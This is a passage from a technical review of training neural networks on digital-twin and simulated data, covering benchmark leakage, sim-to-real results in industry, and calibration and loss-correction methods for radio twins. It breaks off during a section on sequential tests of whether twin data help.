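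The problem is widespread. Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 40 of 41 studies using the CWRU recordings had a test design open to this kind of bias, and another in which only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that they then examined, none described keeping the training and test bearings apart, and five reported 100% accuracy. In earlier experiments, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers used different bearings for training and testing, although having fewer bearings to train on may have caused part of the drop.

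This kind of leakage can only benefit a network that trains on real faults as well as twin data. Wang and colleagues cut the XJTU-SY recordings into overlapping pieces, each sharing three quarters of its readings with the next, and do not mention keeping the bearings used for training separate from those used for testing. If pieces of one recording ended up in both the training and test sets, their 90.5% result overstates how well the network would do on a new bearing.

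The popular data sets also represent working factories poorly. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) notes that faulty cases far outnumber healthy ones in the CWRU recordings, the reverse of normal operation. According to Vieira and colleagues, those recordings contain only one healthy configuration, with one good bearing at each end of the motor. Tests on them therefore give little indication of how often a detector would raise false alarms on other healthy machines.

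Those false alarms can be very common. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Framework For Updating Digital Twins*, trained a classifier on simulated movements of a small robot arm. On the real arm, it recognized only 6% of healthy runs as healthy, because the twin left out communication delays and slack in the gears. Correcting the twin with 90 real runs raised the figure to 62%, but 80 of those runs contained faults. Software created these faults by freezing a motor's command or adding a constant error to it. Such faults begin suddenly at full strength, whereas a worn gear or bearing deteriorates gradually and may affect other parts.

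Some studies test only on simulated data. *The Use of Digital Twins in Finite Element* (2021) trained a network to recognize broken bars in a simulated motor and tested it on the same kind of simulation. In Ma, Flanigan and Bergés's *Digital Twin Technologies in Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a study of a footbridge, the "real" measurements were simulated ones with added noise, as in Ritto and Rochinha's bar study. Ma and colleagues found that the approximate location of a fault carried over to the "real" measurements without correction, but its severity did not. The twin's data and the "real" measurements came from the same bridge model, so a real bridge would probably be harder to diagnose.

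Researchers also tend to choose settings using the same rig on which they report their results. Xia and colleagues used five periods in their cycle module because that number performed best in their comparison on the same motor. Conen and colleagues chose the form of one model by how well it transferred from simulation to the real beam, and that model still failed. An engineer whose machine has never failed has no fault data to guide such choices, and would have to fix the settings in advance or borrow them from another machine.

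*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that bring physical knowledge into fault diagnosis and prediction, through simulated data or in other ways. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional methods produced, but they concentrated on lithium-ion batteries and bearings, and most each offered a solution to only one specific problem. Braun and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to support some of the other claimed benefits.

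## Results from systems in commercial operation

Retailers that order thousands of products automatically need to know how much stock will arrive in the coming weeks, because their warehouses can receive only a limited amount at once. The volume depends on the ordering policy, the program that decides how much of each product to buy. When a company introduces a new policy, it may have plenty of real data, but all of it comes from earlier policies and doesn't show how the new one behaves.

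Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, trained a forecaster on simulated runs of a new ordering policy. They tested it on records from two commercial deployments at "a major retailer", presumably Amazon, where all five work. The retailer used a new policy to order about 20,000 products for a year in the first deployment, and a different policy to order about 100,000 products for three months in the second.

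### Recorded demand, simulated stock

The simulator replays demand, prices and suppliers' delivery times as recorded, on the assumption that the ordering policy does not affect them. It recalculates the orders, arrivals and stock. Each week the new policy chooses an order for every product, the order arrives after the recorded delivery time, and

new stock = old stock + arrivals − demand, or zero if demand is larger.

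The company can also discourage ordering when warehouses are busy by adding an internal charge to every incoming unit. Wang and colleagues simulated the policy under many invented sequences of this charge. They then trained a neural network to predict the total volume of arrivals from recent stock and orders, expected demand and the planned charge.

The simulator is a mixed twin of one supply chain, with exact stock equations and other parts learned from the company's records. The researchers, who call it just a simulator, fitted it before each test period and did not report updating it afterwards, so strictly it is a digital model.

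The simulator was not very accurate. Even when it was given the actual demand and delivery times and reset to the real stock levels every week, its total volume of arrivals was off by an average of 13.2% in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second. For individual products in the first deployment, simulated sales explained 92% of the variation in real sales (R² = 0.92). The equivalent figure was 81% for stock but only 24% for orders. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simulator leaves out practical constraints that alter the real orders.

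The table compares the forecaster with a network of the same design trained on real data from earlier policies. It gives the average error in the forecast total, in percent.

| Deployment | Training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Real, earlier policies | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| First | Simulated, new policy | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
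| First | Simulated, corrected with early real data | 11.8 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Second | Real, earlier policies | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| Second | Simulated, new policy | 12.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Second | Simulated, corrected with early real data | 12.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

Training on simulated data lowered the error by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the first deployment and by 12.5 to 18.7 in the second. A linear correction, real volume = a + b × forecast, lowered it by up to 2.5 points more. The correction was refitted every week once the new policy had run for four weeks. In the first deployment, it slightly raised the errors of the network trained on earlier policies.

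### Why old real data did worse

Suppose a product sells 100 units a week and the old policy keeps four weeks of sales in stock. If weekly sales rise to 110, the policy orders 110 units to replace those sold and another 40 to raise its stock from 400 to 440, for a total of 150. A new policy that keeps six weeks of sales in stock would order 170. A network trained on the old policy's records will forecast about 150 no matter how many years they cover, while even a rough simulation of the new policy includes the larger order.

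The crossover calculation assumed that real measurements are correct on average, but records from an old policy have their own bias. When both these records and simulated data are plentiful, the source with the smaller bias gives the lower error.

One check in the study suggests that the real historical data was heavily biased. Networks trained on it had errors of 11.5 to 11.9% on held-out real data from the period of the second deployment, but 25 to 28% on the results of the new policy. The held-out data probably came from products still under earlier policies, in which case the change of policy more than doubled the error.

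The simulator's errors on individual products mattered less because the forecast was for a total. If 20,000 products of equal size each had an independent error of 100%, the total would typically be off by 100%/√20,000, or 0.7%. Most of the simulator's 13% error in the total therefore probably came from errors that many products shared. The same simulator could be a poor source of training data for forecasting a single product. When Wang and colleagues forecast the total by adding up separate predictions for each product, the errors in the second deployment rose to between 16.4% and 20.1%.

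They say they cannot identify the cause of the improvement from their results. The simulated data came from the right policy but also covered a wider range of charges than the historical data. Training another network on simulated runs of the old policy would have helped separate these effects.

In the first deployment, the improvement may also be partly due to chance. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the errors were 11.7 ± 2.8% and 14.8 ± 3.1%, and the ranges overlap at the other horizons too. Both networks forecast the same weeks, so comparing their errors week by week would have been a sharper test, but the study reports only separate averages. The difference in the second deployment is much larger, but it comes from only about 13 weekly forecasts over three months, and errors in neighbouring weeks are unlikely to be independent.

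The replay assumed that the ordering policy does not affect demand or delivery times, which was only approximately true. The retailer had assigned the first new policy to products at random, which allowed a direct check, and both demand and delivery times differed slightly between products with and without the policy. Larger orders, for example, may take longer to arrive.

The ordering policies were in commercial use, but the forecaster was tested on past data. The researchers trained it only on data from before each test period, which makes the test fair, but they did not measure whether better forecasts would have saved money. Both deployments used one company's own simulator, so another retailer might get different results.

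### A demonstration room and a pilot plant

There is very little evidence from working factories and infrastructure. Most published tests use demonstration rooms, pilot plants or stored images, and companies rarely report how a network performs in routine use.

At Hitachi, Zhuge, Lee and colleagues, in *Active Sim-to-Real Gap Reduction for Industrial Inspection*, trained a detector to find a pressure gauge on a wall. They built a virtual room and a matching real demonstration room, so this was neither routine use nor a pilot in a working plant. After training on 550 simulated images, the detector had an average precision of 0.98 in simulation but only 0.25 on real photographs, where it found 13 of 47 gauges. (They averaged the precision over several overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.)

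The detector failed on a real gauge that looked slightly different from the simulated one, but it found a printed picture of the simulated gauge in the real room. It did so even though the virtual room had a red floor and ceiling, while the real one had a grey carpet and a mostly white ceiling. The difference between the gauges therefore probably mattered more than the difference between the rooms.

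Adding 50 real photographs to the training data raised the detector's average precision to 0.74. A further training step that made the network represent matching real and simulated images similarly raised it to 0.89, and the detector then found 42 of the 47 gauges. Zhuge and colleagues did not train a detector on the 50 photographs alone, so the contribution of the simulated images is unknown. Only three of the 50 test photographs contained no gauge, too few to estimate how often the detector would raise false alarms.

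Urgo, Terkaj and Simonetti (2024), in *Monitoring manufacturing systems using AI*, included a network trained only on real data. They studied a research pilot plant in Milan that repairs and recycles circuit boards. The plant's conveyor sensors don't identify which pallet is where, so the researchers wanted to track pallets and boards with cameras. They used a 3D twin of the plant to produce about 40,000 labelled images.

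The twin greatly reduced labelling work. Three people took 515 minutes to label 722 photographs of the plant, while the software labelled 4,960 simulated images in under 16 minutes.

| Training data | Test images | Mean average precision (overlap of at least 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 99.1% |
| Simulated | Real | 54.5% |
| Real | Real, a different selection | 71.8% |
| Simulated, then real | Real | 90.0% |

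The network trained on simulated images alone had trouble with crowded scenes and did better on objects in the centre of a plain background. Fine-tuning it on about 470 real photographs raised its score to 90.0%, compared with 71.8% for the network trained on about 540 real photographs. The two networks were tested on different photographs and trained with different settings, so the 18-point difference is only a rough estimate of the twin's contribution. Urgo and colleagues also showed that the cameras could follow a single pallet between fixed positions on the conveyors, but this was a proof of concept and not routine monitoring.

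### Images from working production lines

Two other studies tested networks on images from commercial production. *Fully-Synthetic Training for Visual Quality Inspection in Automotive Production* (Huber, Knoll and Guthe, 2025) covered three inspections on a car assembly line. The networks had to check for two screws near a door lock, check for a plastic cover under a door handle, and read the model label on the back of the car.

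The detectors for each task trained on 10,000 images, rendered from the design files with random materials and lighting. The design files describe a product, so they are not a twin of a particular car or production line. On images from the production line, the detectors were right 98 to 100% of the time. The same types of detector trained on 400 to 1,800 real images scored 96 to 100%.

Realistic materials worked less well than random ones. For the door lock, a network trained on photorealistic images scored 84% on the production line, while one trained on images with random materials scored 100%. This resembles the result for varied virtual cabinets. New car parts may also suit simulation unusually well. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) notes that design files may leave out wear and deformation, but a rigid part that has just left the factory has little of either.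 Huber and colleagues found flexible parts such as wires much harder, because workers can install them in many shapes.

The door-lock test included 40 images of faulty assemblies, and the cover test included 20. Perfect scores on these images are encouraging but can't rule out a miss rate of several percent. The researchers intended the method for the production line and say they tried it on more than ten further inspections, but they report no results from routine use.

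*Synthetic Training Data Generation for Deep Learning-Based Billet Detection in Rolling Mills* (Luschkova, Schorr and Dahmen, 2022) uses images from a mill run by the German steelmaker Saarstahl. The mill needs to track billets, bars of hot steel whose identification marks disappear during rolling. The researchers used what they call a partial digital twin to place simulated billets in photographs of the idle mill, and trained a billet detection network only on these composite images.

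On 323 labelled images from the working mill, the average overlap between predicted and correct boxes rose from 0.68 with 1,000 simulated training images to 0.74 with 30,000. The study included no comparison network trained on real images. This was also a research trial on stored footage, and it tested detection in individual images, the first step towards tracking.

### Networks in control of live equipment

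Controlling equipment is more demanding for a neural network than analysing images, and few networks that do it have been used outside a simulator. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies on building control by reinforcement learning had progressed to real buildings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that all the peer-reviewed field experiments in homes known to its authors lasted a combined 43 days. These figures cover advanced controllers in general, so there must be even less evidence for those trained on a digital twin. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of such learned controllers in large data centres as still at an early stage.

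Meta has the longest record of live use among these cases. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a network that sets how much air the fans supply to the servers. The company trained it in a physics-based simulator of its buildings, starting from recorded conditions and trying different airflows. The simulator also let the company train the network on weather and server loads missing from the records.

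The network has controlled the airflow in one pilot region since 2021. Over the first few years it cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta says temperatures never left the permitted range. The energy saving is plausible, because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so cutting airflow by about 7% would be enough to achieve it. By 2024 the company was extending the system to its other existing data centres, but it gave no results from them.

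This is the company's own account, and it compares the network with the previous control system. That comparison is the right one for deciding whether to install the network, but it does not show how much the simulated data contributed. A network trained only on the records, or a better hand-written rule, might have saved much of the same energy.

A shorter trial in Germany had a less favourable result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The simulator seemed accurate after calibration, with errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. However, several fitted parameters were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which can be a sign of physics missing from the simulator or faulty measurements.

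Over 90 simulated days, the trained controller cut operating costs by 18%, from 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour under the factory's usual rules to 7.2 cents. In three-day trials on the real system, operating costs were 8.6 cents with the controller and 8.3 cents with the usual rules. The heating water fell short of the required temperature by an average of 3.5 °C with the controller, compared with 1.1 °C with the usual rules. The two real trials were short and started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost may not mean much, but there was no sign of the saving seen in simulation.

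## Methods that correct for an imperfect twin, compared

The engineers in Darmstadt trained their controller on a calibrated simulator, but it saved money only in simulation. Besides calibrating a twin, engineers can use a small set of real data to estimate how uncertain the twin's parameters are, to retrain the network, or to correct the loss that the network minimizes. Researchers have tried all four approaches on wireless networks, where a twin predicts how a radio signal travels through a street or building. Ruah and colleagues, in their review of methods for radio twins, treat the main approaches as complementary and evaluate each one separately, so there is no overall ranking based on the same real data.

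### Calibration by gradient descent

Radio twins often use ray tracing, which finds the direct and reflected paths a signal can take from the transmitter to the receiver and adds up the signals that arrive along them. Wall positions determine the length of each path, and wall materials determine how much each reflection weakens the signal. Engineers can scan the shape of a corridor with a phone in a few minutes, but they have no comparable method for measuring the properties of its materials, so they often take those values from standard tables.

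A differentiable simulator speeds up calibration, because it also calculates how much the mismatch between simulated and measured signals would change with a small change in each material value. It applies the chain rule of calculus to every step of the simulation, as training software does for a network's weights. Gradient descent then changes all the values at once, in the direction that reduces the mismatch:

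new values = old values − step size × gradient of the mismatch.

The materials do not affect where the paths run, so the program can find the paths once and reuse them at every step. *Sionna RT* (2023) introduces such a ray tracer and explains that the goal is to predict the measurements as well as possible, not necessarily to find the true material values.

In *Learning Radio Environments by Differentiable Ray Tracing* (2023), Hoydis, Aït Aoudia and colleagues tested the method on real measurements from a hallway at the University of Stuttgart. Their 3D model contained only the visible walls, floor and ceiling. They calibrated it on 5,000 measured positions and tested it on 4,900 others.

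| Material values | Average error in received power | Average error in delay spread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tables | 4.93 dB | 54% |
| One fitted material for each type of surface | 2.16 dB | 24% |
| Fitted values that vary from point to point | 1.00 dB | 13% |

Delay spread measures how far apart in time the signals from different paths arrive. An error of 4.93 dB puts the predicted power off by a factor of about three, while an error of 1 dB puts it off by about 26%. In the most accurate version, a small neural network takes a position on a surface and outputs the material values there. It assigned high reflectivity where the real building has a metal grid and a magnetic board, although the 3D model contains neither.

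Hoydis and colleagues warn that the values fitted for such flexible materials partly make up for wrong geometry and for physics that the simulation leaves out, and that the point-by-point version generalizes poorly to areas without measurements. Their test could not show this second weakness because they drew the test positions at random from the same hallway, close to other measured positions.

Few engineers who are short of data will have 5,000 measurements. In *Propagation-Consistent Wireless Environment Digital Twin Construction Under Sparse Measurements*, Ai, Xu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a twin of a corridor in Nanjing with only 30. They first combined the measurements with the scanned geometry to estimate the signal at many other positions, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. They then fitted the twin's material properties to these estimates by gradient descent, giving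 less weight to the more uncertain ones.

In a test on 132 real links with new transmitter and receiver positions, the average error was 3.0 dB, compared with 6.0 dB for standard materials. Gradient descent directly on the 30 measurements gave 5.8 dB, hardly better than no calibration. Like a data-driven twin, the intermediate estimates help by adding assumptions about how signals vary from place to place rather than new measurements.

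Calibration reduced the twin's error but did not eliminate it. Ai and colleagues used both the calibrated twin and one with standard materials to predict how much a reflecting panel in the corridor would strengthen the signal in an adjacent room. The measured gain, averaged over eight panel positions, was 2.15 dB. The calibrated twin predicted 3.67 dB and the standard-material twin 7.15 dB, but both correctly identified the best position. Ai and colleagues also found that a network trained on data from the calibrated twin did better on real measurements than one trained on data from the standard-material twin.

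### A wall two centimetres out of place

Fitting materials fails when the main error is in the geometry, as the earlier example of two radio signals that cancel suggested. *Calibrating Wireless Ray Tracing for Digital Twinning using Local Phase Error Estimates* (Ruah, Simeone and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a simple case. A transmitter and a receiver stand 24 m apart between two parallel walls, with no direct path between them. The 6 GHz signal has a wavelength of 5 cm.

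The given positions make the path via one wall 520 wavelengths long and the path via the other 600. The difference is a whole number of wavelengths, so the two signals arrive in step and strengthen each other. In the twin, the second wall is 0.4 wavelengths (2 cm) too far away, which lengthens its path to 600.48 wavelengths. The two signals therefore arrive almost exactly out of step and nearly cancel.

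No choice of wall material in the twin can correct this. If both walls reflect equally well, the strengths of the two signals are proportional to 1/520 and 1/600. Their sum is about 10.5 times as strong when they arrive in step as when they are 0.48 of a cycle apart. To match the measured signal, the twin's walls would have to reflect about 10.5 times as strongly as the real ones, which is impossible for walls made of something like concrete.

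Ruah and colleagues simulated 50 noisy measurements with the wall in the right place, then calibrated the faulty twin in three ways. In the first, they treated the twin's predicted phases as correct (a wave's phase is its position in its cycle when it arrives). The predicted power was then off by about 25% when the measurements covered a band of less than 5 MHz, and by about 79% at 500 MHz. The error was larger with the wider band because it included more frequencies at which the wrong phases conflicted with the measurements.

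The second method ignored phase and compared only the power arriving at each delay. Its error was about 100% for bandwidths below 20 MHz but fell to 8% at 500 MHz. The two signals arrive 13.3 nanoseconds apart, so separating them takes a bandwidth of about 75 MHz (one divided by the time difference). With a narrower bandwidth, the method cannot determine how much power came from each wall.

The third method gives every simulated path an unknown phase correction for each measurement. It then alternates between two steps, in a procedure called expectation-maximization:

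1. Keep the materials fixed and estimate the phase corrections, along with their uncertainty.
2. Keep the phase corrections fixed and adjust the materials by gradient descent.

The third method's error was about 0.2% for bands above 50 MHz, and it outperformed the other two methods from 2 MHz upwards. The corrections need measurements detailed enough to tell the paths apart, and they are unnecessary when the geometry is nearly right. In a larger simulated scene based on a university campus in London, the third method outperformed the first only when the receiver was misplaced by more than a tenth of a wavelength.

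After this calibration, the wall in the twin is still 2 cm out of place. The phase corrections apply to the measured positions and are little help in predicting the phases at new ones. The power errors above do not reflect this, because Ruah and colleagues added the power of each path separately, without interference. A twin calibrated this way can have the right average power but still place the strong and weak spots a few centimetres from their true positions. An engineer using it to train a network that depends on those spots should probably randomize the phases.

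In most of these tests, the same ray tracer with different settings stood in for reality. A harder test used a simulator that solves the equations of electromagnetism directly, so it included waves bending around a metal obstacle, which the twin left out. With the wall misplaced by a quarter of a wavelength, the third method still gave the most accurate prediction at a receiver position not used for calibration. The researchers left tests on real measurements for future work.

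### Many plausible twins in place of one

With few measurements, many sets of parameter values fit almost equally well. Calibration picks one set, whereas Bayesian methods consider all of them. Engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the parameters before seeing the data. They then use the data to update the prior to a posterior, which gives more weight to values that fit. Finally, they draw many sets of values from the posterior, build a twin from each, and train the network on data from all the twins. This is parameter randomization in which the measurements determine the range of values.

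*A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection* (Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi, 2022) tests this on four devices that send packets of data to one base station over a shared channel. A device that transmits alone always succeeds. When two transmit at once, one packet gets through 80% of the time and both get through the other 20%. When three or four transmit at once, all the packets are lost. The twin has to learn these probabilities, and how often new packets appear, from a short recording of the devices transmitting at random. The researchers then trained networks in the twin to decide when each device should transmit.

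With a recording of 10 time steps, the networks trained on many sampled twins delivered 20% more packets than those trained on the single most probable twin. With longer recordings, the two approaches performed about equally well, and both came close to networks trained on the true channel. These are averages over 50 repetitions.

An example suggests where the gain comes from. Suppose three devices never transmitted at once in the recording. The most probable twin then assigns equal probability to every outcome, from zero to three packets received. The average is 1.5 packets, which looks better than the one packet from a device transmitting alone. With the priors that Ruah and colleagues chose, the average over the sampled twins is also 1.5. But in the most probable twin, each attempt has a new chance of success, so devices that collide can try again. In about a quarter of the sampled twins,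 three simultaneous transmissions almost always fail, so trying again doesn't help. Training on those twins as well should make the networks more cautious about transmitting at once, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

The result also depends on the prior. Their prior gave each possible outcome a weight of 0.01, as if it had already occurred a hundredth of a time. If two devices transmit together once and one packet arrives, the sampled twins give this outcome an average probability of 1.01/1.03, or 98%. With a weight of 1 for each outcome, the average would be 2/4, or 50%. The true probability is 80%. More data would bring both averages close to 80%, but the method is meant to help when data are scarce.

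The experiment also favoured the Bayesian approach because the real channel was itself simulated and belonged to the family of channels that the twin could represent. If that family left out some of the physics, sampling more twins from it would not add what was missing.

The sampled twins can also show which real data to collect next, since their predictions differ under the conditions that the recorded data leave uncertain. Ruah and colleagues collected data in rounds of five steps, choosing transmissions to target those conditions. After two rounds, the trained networks delivered 18.5% more packets than networks based on random data collection, but the advantage shrank in later rounds.

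### Fine-tuning with very few examples

Calibration and Bayesian sampling leave the network's training procedure unchanged. Fine-tuning instead keeps the twin as it is and adjusts the network on real measurements, usually in much smaller steps than in the training on twin data. In the beam-prediction experiment, Jiang and Alkhateeb used a step size of 0.01 for training on twin data and 0.0001 for fine-tuning, so each real example changed the weights only slightly.

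The crossover example shows why fine-tuning should take few, small steps. In that example, moving the twin's parameters a fraction f of the way to the measured averages has the same effect as giving the real data weight f in a mix, so the best f with 40 measurements is again one third. With five measurements, the best f is only 6%, and it reduces the error from 0.25 for the twin alone to 0.24. Fine-tuning all the way to the averages of those five measurements would raise the error to 4.

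If each training step covers 1% of the remaining distance, an engineer with 40 measurements should stop after about 40 steps, and one with five measurements should stop after about six. Choosing when to stop normally requires holding back some real data, which is hard to do with only five measurements.

The quality of the twin matters most when real examples are scarcest, because so few examples leave the twin's errors uncorrected. With fewer than about 20 real positions, Jiang and Alkhateeb's network pretrained on data from a twin with idealized antenna beams still did worse than the one pretrained on data from a twin with measured beams.

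The examples also have to cover the conditions in which the network will be used. If all the real positions were on one of the two streets, the fine-tuning data would contain no information about errors on the other, and changes to the shared weights could make predictions there better or worse. A second network for another task would need its own labelled examples, whereas a calibrated twin can supply data for both.

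### Correcting the training loss

Prediction-powered inference uses real examples to measure how much the twin distorts the training loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to calculate confidence intervals from a small set of real data and many predictions by a machine-learning model. The intervals are valid even when the predictions are poor, and they narrow as the predictions improve.

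To train a network this way, an engineer needs n real inputs with measured labels and a much larger number, N, of real inputs without labels. In a radio network, the inputs could be the positions of phones and the labels the best beams for reaching them. The twin calculates a label for every input, including the n inputs whose labels are already known. The corrected loss is

average loss on the N inputs, with twin labels
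+ (average loss on the n inputs, with measured labels − average loss on the n inputs, with twin labels).

The part in brackets is the correction. Both groups of inputs come from the same distribution, and the twin labels them in the same way, so the two terms with twin labels have the same expected value. They have opposite signs, so they cancel on average and leave the expected loss on measured labels. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased however wrong the twin is, provided the twin was not fitted to the n measured labels.

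Suppose a model has to learn one number, the average signal strength in a district, and its loss is the squared error. The twin gives an average of 30 dB over 10,000 positions. An engineer measures the signal at four other positions in the district.

| Position | Twin (dB) | Measured (dB) | Difference (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| 2 | 28 | 26 | −2 |
| 3 | 25 | 21 | −4 |
| 4 | 29 | 26 | −3 |
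| Average | 29 | 26 | −3 |

The corrected loss is lowest at 30 − 3 = 27 dB. This is 1 dB higher than the measurements alone would give because, according to the twin, signals at the four measured positions are 1 dB weaker than in the district as a whole. The corrected estimate also has a much smaller standard error, 0.4 dB instead of 2.0 dB, because the differences range over only 2 dB, while the measured values range over 10 dB.

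A constant error in the twin does no harm here, whatever its size, but an erratic error does. If the twin's labels varied as much as the measured ones but had no relation to them, the differences between the two would have twice the variance of the measurements, and the correction would add more noise than the twin removed. Engineers can guard against this by multiplying both twin terms by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The loss stays unbiased for any fixed λ, because the two terms still cancel on average, and λ = 0 leaves only the measured labels. The best λ depends on how closely the twin's labels follow the measured ones, which the engineer has to estimate from the same few measurements.

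An alternative is to train on all the labels together and treat the twin's labels as real. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) shows that this divides the sums in the correction by the total number of inputs, N + n, instead of the number with measured labels, n. With 150 measured labels among 30,000 inputs, this makes the correction 200 times too small.

*Automatic AI Model Selection for Wireless Systems* (2024) applies this kind of correction to a digital twin that simulates many network conditions, in order to choose a suitable AI model for each.

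### Using each measurement twice

The plain method needs measured labels that were not used to fit the twin. Otherwise the twin will look too accurate on them, and the correction will be too small. Setting aside half the labels for the correction solves this but leaves less data for calibrating the twin.

Cross-validation avoids splitting the measurements into one set for fitting the twin and another for checking it. With 40 measurements, for example, an engineer can divide them into eight groups of five and, for each group, fit a twin to the other 35 measurements and compare it with the five left out. The loss then averages the labels and corrections from all eight twins. Each measurement helps to fit seven twins and check the eighth, but the engineer has to run eight calibrations instead of one.

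*Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2024) tested this version with an adjustable weight λ. In one experiment, a model chose antenna beams for 38,038 simulated positions, of which only 300 or 3,000 had true labels. A neural network fitted to the labelled positions supplied the other labels, so it was closer to a data-driven twin than to a physics-based one.

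Treating those labels as real gave no clear benefit over training on the true labels alone. The plain correction helped somewhat, and the cross-validated version with adjustable λ did best, especially when there were few true labels.

Another test used real Wi-Fi measurements from one floor of a building, where a model had to work out a phone's position from signal strengths. The plain correction did worse than training on the true labels alone, even with an adjustable λ. Half of the true labels had gone into fitting the network that supplied the other labels, so even λ = 0 would have left only the remaining half for training. Both cross-validated versions did clearly better than the true labels alone.

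### Where the twin is right only in some places

A single correction can also fail when the twin is accurate in some conditions and poor in others. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied this in a simulated city, where a network had to predict the best beam direction from the phone's position. Their stand-in for a twin ignored the buildings and always pointed the beam straight at the phone. That is correct when the phone is in line of sight, but often badly wrong when a building blocks the path and the strongest signal arrives by reflection.

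The experiments used true labels for as few as 150 of the 30,000 training positions. The table shows the median results of 10 runs with 150 true labels.

| Training method | Line of sight | Blocked by buildings |
|---|---|---|
| True labels alone | Less accurate than with twin labels | Baseline |
| Twin labels treated as real | Almost perfect | Worse than true labels alone |
| Plain correction | Almost perfect | Worse than true labels alone |
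| Correction with one λ everywhere | About the same as true labels alone | About the same as true labels alone |
| Separate λ for each condition | Almost perfect | About the same as true labels alone |

The plain correction also did worse than the true labels alone across the whole city. It removes the average distortion of the loss, but the twin's errors in blocked areas vary so much from place to place that a correction estimated from 150 labels is very noisy. With a single adjustable λ, these errors caused training to drive λ to zero, which also discarded the twin's good labels in the line of sight.

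The context-aware version calculates a separate λ for each condition. At every training step, it compares the network updates that the twin labels and the true labels would each produce, and λ is large where the two agree. In the blocked areas, this version performed only about as well as training on the true labels alone, so an engineer who needs good predictions there still needs more real data or a better twin.

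This twin was also unusually easy to improve. To use the method, an engineer has to know which positions are in the line of sight, and would normally work that out from a map of the buildings. The same map could be added to the twin. The approach is more convincing when engineers know where a twin is unreliable but cannot fix it, as with a machine whose behaviour at high temperatures is hard to model.

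### Choosing a method

Most of these comparisons used a second simulator in place of real measurements, including the tests with the misplaced wall and the shared channel and both experiments with prediction-powered beam selection. They show that a method can correct a known kind of error, but a twin of a real street may have several kinds at once. The calibrations in Stuttgart and Nanjing and the fine-tuning experiment used real radio measurements. The Wi-Fi test did too, but it had no physics-based twin. The practical case is therefore stronger for calibration and fine-tuning than for Bayesian twins and prediction-powered inference, even though the corrected loss has the clearest mathematical guarantee.

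| Method | Real data needed | What it corrects | What remains | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by gradient descent | Measurements of the signals that the twin simulates: thousands, or tens with extra assumptions | Parameter values | Wrong geometry and missing physics, sometimes hidden in the fitted values | Several networks will train on the same twin |
| Calibration with phase correction | Measurements detailed enough to separate the paths | Material values that small geometry errors would distort | The geometry itself, and so the phases at new positions | Positions are uncertain by more than about a tenth of a wavelength |
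| Bayesian twins | A few measurements and a reasonable prior | Overconfidence in a single twin | Physics missing from every sampled twin, or a misleading prior | Calibration data are few and a wrong decision is costly |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples of the network's own task, from about 20 in an easy case | Network errors that the examples reveal | Errors in conditions without examples | The twin is roughly right and labels are affordable |
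| Plain prediction-powered inference | Labelled examples not used to fit the twin, and many unlabelled real inputs | The average distortion of the training loss | Noise from errors that vary between inputs | The twin's errors are much the same everywhere |
| Cross-validated version | The same, but each labelled example can also help fit the twin | The same, with less waste of real data | The same noise, plus the cost of several calibrations | Labels are too few to set some aside |
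| Context-aware version | Labelled examples from every condition | Too much or too little trust in the twin in each condition | Dependence on real data where the twin is poor | Engineers know where the twin is unreliable |

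## Testing whether a twin's data help, with few real measurements

After correcting a twin as far as possible, an engineer still has to decide whether to train on its data. The direct test is to train one network on the real examples alone and another on the real and twin examples together, then compare their losses on fresh real samples. Each sample used in this comparison is one fewer for training, so the test should stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Tao and colleagues compared two tests that can stop early in this way, an existing one and a faster one of their own.

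### A bet on the twin

The existing test works like a gambler betting that the twin data help. For each fresh sample, the engineer takes the loss of the network trained without twin data and subtracts the loss of the network trained with them. If no loss can exceed L, dividing this difference by 2L and adding ½ gives a number δ between 0 and 1, which is above 0.5 when the twin data helped on that sample. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after each sample

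new wealth = old wealth × (1 + μ(δ − 0.5)),

where μ sets the size of the bet. Once the wealth reaches 1/α, the engineer stops and concludes that the twin data help. Here α is the highest acceptable probability of reaching that conclusion wrongly.

With α = 0.05, the target is 20. If μ = 1 and every sample gives δ = 0.6, the wealth grows by 10% each time. It is 19.2 after 31 samples and passes 20 at the 32nd.

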